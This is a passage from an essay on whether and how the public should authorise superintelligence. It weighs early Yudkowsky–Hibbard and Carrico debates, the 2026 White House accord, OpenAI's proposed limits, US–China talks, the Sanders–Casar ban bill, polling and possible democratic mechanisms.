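The Institute had already dismissed regulation. In a passage that Hibbard quotes, *Creating Friendly AI* predicted that any rules Congress adopted would be "completely unworkable". It also considered them unnecessary, because the most advanced projects would have the brightest researchers, who were the most likely to get friendliness right. In *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, a mailing-list reply later that month, Yudkowsky (2003) wrote, "There is no divine right of democracy; it does not confer infallibility." He thought Congress was dangerous because it couldn't understand how little it knew, and because voters' backing made politicians too sure of themselves to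 survive a problem that left no room for error.

Yudkowsky and Hibbard were partly addressing different questions. Yudkowsky was asking whether the machine would work, and a majority vote can't make a faulty design work. Hibbard was asking whom the machine would serve, and Estlund's expert/boss fallacy implies that knowing how to build it doesn't entitle anyone to decide that. Having bright researchers also offers little protection if their employers choose the goals.

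As Hibbard predicted, wealthy companies with enormous computers now build the most capable models. Yudkowsky's low opinion of Congress has also held up fairly well. In September 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reported that Congress had so far done little to rein in the AI industry, though Yudkowsky had predicted bad rules rather than inaction. He now wants an international ban, which only governments could enforce, so he has moved most of the way to Hibbard's position on the need for government action.

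### Carrico's complaint

In *Superlativity as Anti-Democratizing*, the rhetorician Dale Carrico (2007) criticised the way futurists talk about technologies such as self-improving AI and atom-by-atom manufacturing. He argued that this "superlative" talk favours technical solutions chosen by elites, makes competition between companies and armies seem natural, and is especially prone to hype and groupthink. It therefore helps people who are already powerful, even if the speaker is a sincere democrat. Carrico found this at least as troubling as open hostility to democracy, which healthy democracies usually push to the margins.

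Michael Anissimov, insulted by the charge, had asked what right Carrico would have to question a majority that chose to fund such research. Carrico answered that he would have a citizen's right to free speech. He said he would abide by the decision and argue against it or, if he felt strongly enough, break the law openly and accept the penalty. Anissimov explained that he had only meant that democrats must live with results they dislike. He added that futurists who lobbied the public were working through democratic politics, and that a society could legitimately reject these technologies altogether. The physicist Richard Jones said that in the public consultations he knew of, people liked nanotechnology for particular purposes such as medicine but were generally less keen on superlative claims.

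Carrico was right that talk of competition can crowd out other questions. In a speech at a summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, President Trump called the United States the world leader in superintelligence and rejected global regulation of AI, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*. But belief in superintelligence has also inspired some of the strongest demands for democratic control, including a bill in Congress to ban superintelligence. The belief favours elites only when people add that the technology is inevitable, because that leaves voters nothing to decide.

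Carrico also expected that twenty years later people would still find "Robot Gods" only on the science fiction shelves. Nineteen years later, the American and Chinese governments were holding talks on superintelligence. The talks show only that the subject has reached politics, because Trump's officials use "superintelligence" to mean AI in general.

### Builders without privileges

Accused of planning to take over the world, Yudkowsky replied in his 2004 paper on coherent extrapolated volition that the programmers of a friendly AI were "ordinary shmucks" who didn't deserve a larger vote than anyone else. He thought that writing the first superintelligence gave no one special moral privileges, so he looked for a way to refer the question of what it should do back to humanity.

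Yudkowsky offered a test for spotting builders who favour themselves. Suppose a man called Dennis thinks he should own the world, and complains that counting everyone equally is unfair to him. Yudkowsky asks other people what to do about Dennis, but deletes each adviser's own name from the advice before reading it. Advisers then can't recommend giving the world to themselves, and few would recommend giving it to Dennis. That leaves general advice, such as to count everyone. Yudkowsky also joked that he would roll dice for the AI's random starting numbers, in case some numbers would make somebody ruler of Australia.

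This is a good rule for deciding what a superintelligence should do. Yudkowsky didn't apply it to the decision to build one, but it is revealing there too. It changes "My team may switch on its machine once we are confident that it is safe" to "any team may switch on its machine once it is confident." Suppose ten teams have unsafe designs, and each independently has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly thinking its own design is safe. Even if every team means well, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 65 per cent (1 − 0.9¹⁰). If all ten teams judged every design and six had to approve it, the chance of approving any particular unsafe design would be about 0.015 per cent. Real teams share methods and blind spots, so this second figure is far too low.

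Good intentions also don't make a builder answerable to anyone. A court can remove even an executor who means to divide an estate fairly, but nobody can remove a self-appointed builder of superintelligence. Builders would also expose everyone to a risk, even if they shared the benefits fairly. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* notes that prominent researchers have said developing superintelligence without humanity's explicit consent would be an impermissible imposition.

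An emergency can excuse acting without permission. Someone who smells smoke may break down her neighbour's door to put out the fire, but she may not stay and rearrange the furniture. Yudkowsky believed that careless projects were likely to kill everybody. Such an emergency might justify stopping a reckless project without asking the world first, but it wouldn't justify deciding how the world should be run afterwards. Companies racing to build superintelligence have an even weaker claim to this excuse, since they are helping to cause the emergency.

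Delaying superintelligence can also harm people. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, point out that superintelligence might soon lead to technology that prevents death from ageing, so someone who cares a lot about her own survival may want it quickly, even at some risk. About 60 million people die each year. A seventy-year-old with cancer and a healthy child have very different stakes in a ten-year pause, and it isn't obvious how to weigh their interests against each other. That is a reason to ask the people concerned, since neither of them has authorised a company to decide for them.

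### What companies and governments had agreed by December 2026

The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, organised by the Future of Life Institute, makes strong public support a condition for building superintelligence. It had more than 133,000 signatories, including leading AI researchers, when *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* appeared. The signatories chose themselves and make up only about one in 60,000 people worldwide, so the Statement is good evidence that many informed people are worried, but not a reliable measure of wider public opinion. Britain's House of Lords debated a moratorium on superintelligence in early 2026.

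The American government has relied on promises from companies. In late September Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia joined a voluntary White House accord on internal controls, independent audits and board oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering making the accord binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

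The accord gained deadlines on 3 December, when officials met the companies again. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company agreed to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by the end of the month. By 31 January 2027 the companies are to have minimum internal standards, and will "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance. An outside auditor may find problems that a company would rather ignore, but the company hires the auditor and sets its own standards. No developer from outside the United States signed the accord, and voters had a part in it only through the president they elected.

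On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, suggested industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that developers would have to show they had sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control of its future, and asked other developers to make the same commitment. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that they thought society should decide how far superintelligence may surpass people. But they left open what governments would do and how anyone would enforce the limits.

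Society would find it hard to decide on limits using the proposed measure. OpenAI wants to base them on perplexity and other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower score is better. If the model assigns probabilities p₁, …, pₙ to the words that actually come next, its perplexity is (p₁ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n). For two words with probabilities of 1/4 and 1/16, the score is 8. The result depends on the text used and how the software divides it up. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that scores are hard to compare between laboratories and don't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. InfoCom adds that outsiders can't verify OpenAI's published scores because they come from internal code. A legislature that set a limit in these terms would have to rely on the company to report whether it had crossed the limit.

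According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, OpenAI also argues that competition between developers keeps power from concentrating in one organisation. That is true, but five companies with power over everyone else would still be an oligarchy. If those five agree on how capable their products may be, they are no longer competing on the matter that affects the public most. On Ovadya and colleagues' scale of democratic control, OpenAI's plan stays at level 0, where a company decides alone, until some public body has a role in it.

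The leaders of the United States and China also agreed in September to hold a dialogue about superintelligence and set up a system for alerting each other to serious incidents. Before the Shenzhen meeting, U.S. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Afterwards, he said Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that AI makes and not to let it act autonomously in major military actions. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports both Bessent's statement and the account of China's state news agency, which describes a much looser commitment, with Xi calling for AI to remain under human control.

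An alert system could prevent an accidental war, so the talks are worth having even if they achieve nothing else. But they don't amount to permission from the public, because the two countries contain only about a fifth of humanity, and China's 1.4 billion people can't vote their government out.

### What does the public want?

Senator Bernie Sanders has cited polling in support of his bill to ban superintelligence. *Злиття з машинами вже триває* (2026), from the Ukrainian outlet Інше ТВ, reports the figures from his column in The Atlantic: 91 per cent of Americans think AI needs safeguards, 74 per cent don't trust the heads of AI companies, and 73 per cent fear that the technology could threaten humanity's survival. If the same people answered all three questions, at least 38 per cent of them hold all three views (91 + 74 + 73 − 200).

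The report does not name the pollster or give the sample size or the wording of the questions. The sample size may not matter much, since even a random sample of 500 would put the 73 per cent figure within about four points of the true one. The wording matters more, because anyone who thinks the threat is barely possible can answer yes to "Could AI threaten humanity's survival?" Far fewer people would probably answer yes if the question said "will" instead of "could".

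The three questions don't cover whether people want superintelligence or a say in it. Someone can distrust Altman and want safeguards but still hope that a superintelligence will cure her father. She might also want experts to decide. To get evidence of public support, pollsters would have to offer people specific options, such as a ban, a pause until some test is met, or no limit. They would also have to ask separately who should choose among these options, and survey people outside the United States.

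### Four ways to ask permission

National legislation is the only route that courts and police can already enforce. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced their bill on 23 September. It would permanently ban any system that exceeds human cognitive ability, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause the most advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison. Cappelletti names an OpenAI safety researcher and a Google DeepMind engineer among the bill's supporters, but gives it little chance in a Republican Congress. The bill was still in committee when Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026) described it, and Sanders plans to revive it in January.

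Yudkowsky's old worry about unworkable rules applies to the bill's definition. Chess programs exceeded human ability decades ago, so whether a system meets the definition depends on how many abilities count. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* points out that regulators would have to decide when improvement across enough abilities became unacceptable. The proposed department could decide this case by case, as drug regulators do, if it had staff who understood the systems.

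A national law also can't bind other countries, which is why the bill calls for international agreements. Whether a treaty could hold depends on what governments think they would gain by cheating. Suppose each of two governments values joint restraint at 3, racing alone at 2, a race between both at 1, and holding back alone at 0. If p is the chance that the other side holds back, restraint is worth 3p and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), so restraint is better whenever p is above one half. Inspections would then be enough if they raised p above one half for both sides. But if racing alone is worth 4, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, and a treaty needs penalties as well. A government will value racing alone much more if it expects to rule the world with a superintelligence than if it expects to lose control of it.

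Bostrom and colleagues suggest that governments practise on existing global problems before they face superintelligence. They also mention the option of favouring a path that gives one actor a decisive advantage, which it could use to stabilise the world if coordination failed. That might prevent a catastrophe, but everyone else would depend on the goodwill of an actor they did not choose. A treaty at least requires several governments to agree, although a government that imprisons its critics would sign for them without giving them a say. Trump has said that the United States will not allow global regulation of superintelligence.

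A global assembly of ordinary people chosen at random could bypass governments. If 55 per cent of humanity would oppose a project after hearing the evidence, a random assembly of 1,000 would have a majority against it more than 99.9 per cent of the time. About 40 members would be American, and there would probably be no Icelanders. The members could spend months on the question, which billions of voters can't. But someone would have to choose the experts and write the question, and members living under dictatorships might be afraid to speak freely. Companies wouldn't have to obey the result unless governments forced them to. An assembly would therefore work best if a law or treaty made its approval a condition for building superintelligence.

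Broad public ownership would give people a say through shares in the companies building superintelligence. If anyone may buy shares, richer people will have more influence, and most of humanity has very little to invest. If a company worth $800 billion instead gave one equal share to each of eight billion people, each share would be worth $100, and a poor family would have good reason to sell its shares at once. An investor with a little over $400 billion could then buy a majority. A ban on selling would prevent this, but the share would then be a vote that also pays a dividend, and organisers would face all the difficulties of a world election. Public ownership would still spread the profits, which the other routes don't do by themselves, but it would give people no control over a superintelligence that a government built.

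Different bodies could hold the powers to ban superintelligence and to permit it. A country that bans it at home deprives outsiders of some possible benefits, such as earlier cures, but a country that licenses it exposes them to danger, much as an American nuclear test near the border would expose Mexicans to fallout. It would therefore be reasonable for Congress to ban superintelligence with the support of American voters alone, but not to authorise its construction that way. The drawback is that banning would be much easier than permitting, which would harm people who are already old or ill. A ban with a fixed review date would at least require legislators to reconsider while some of those people were still alive to have a say.
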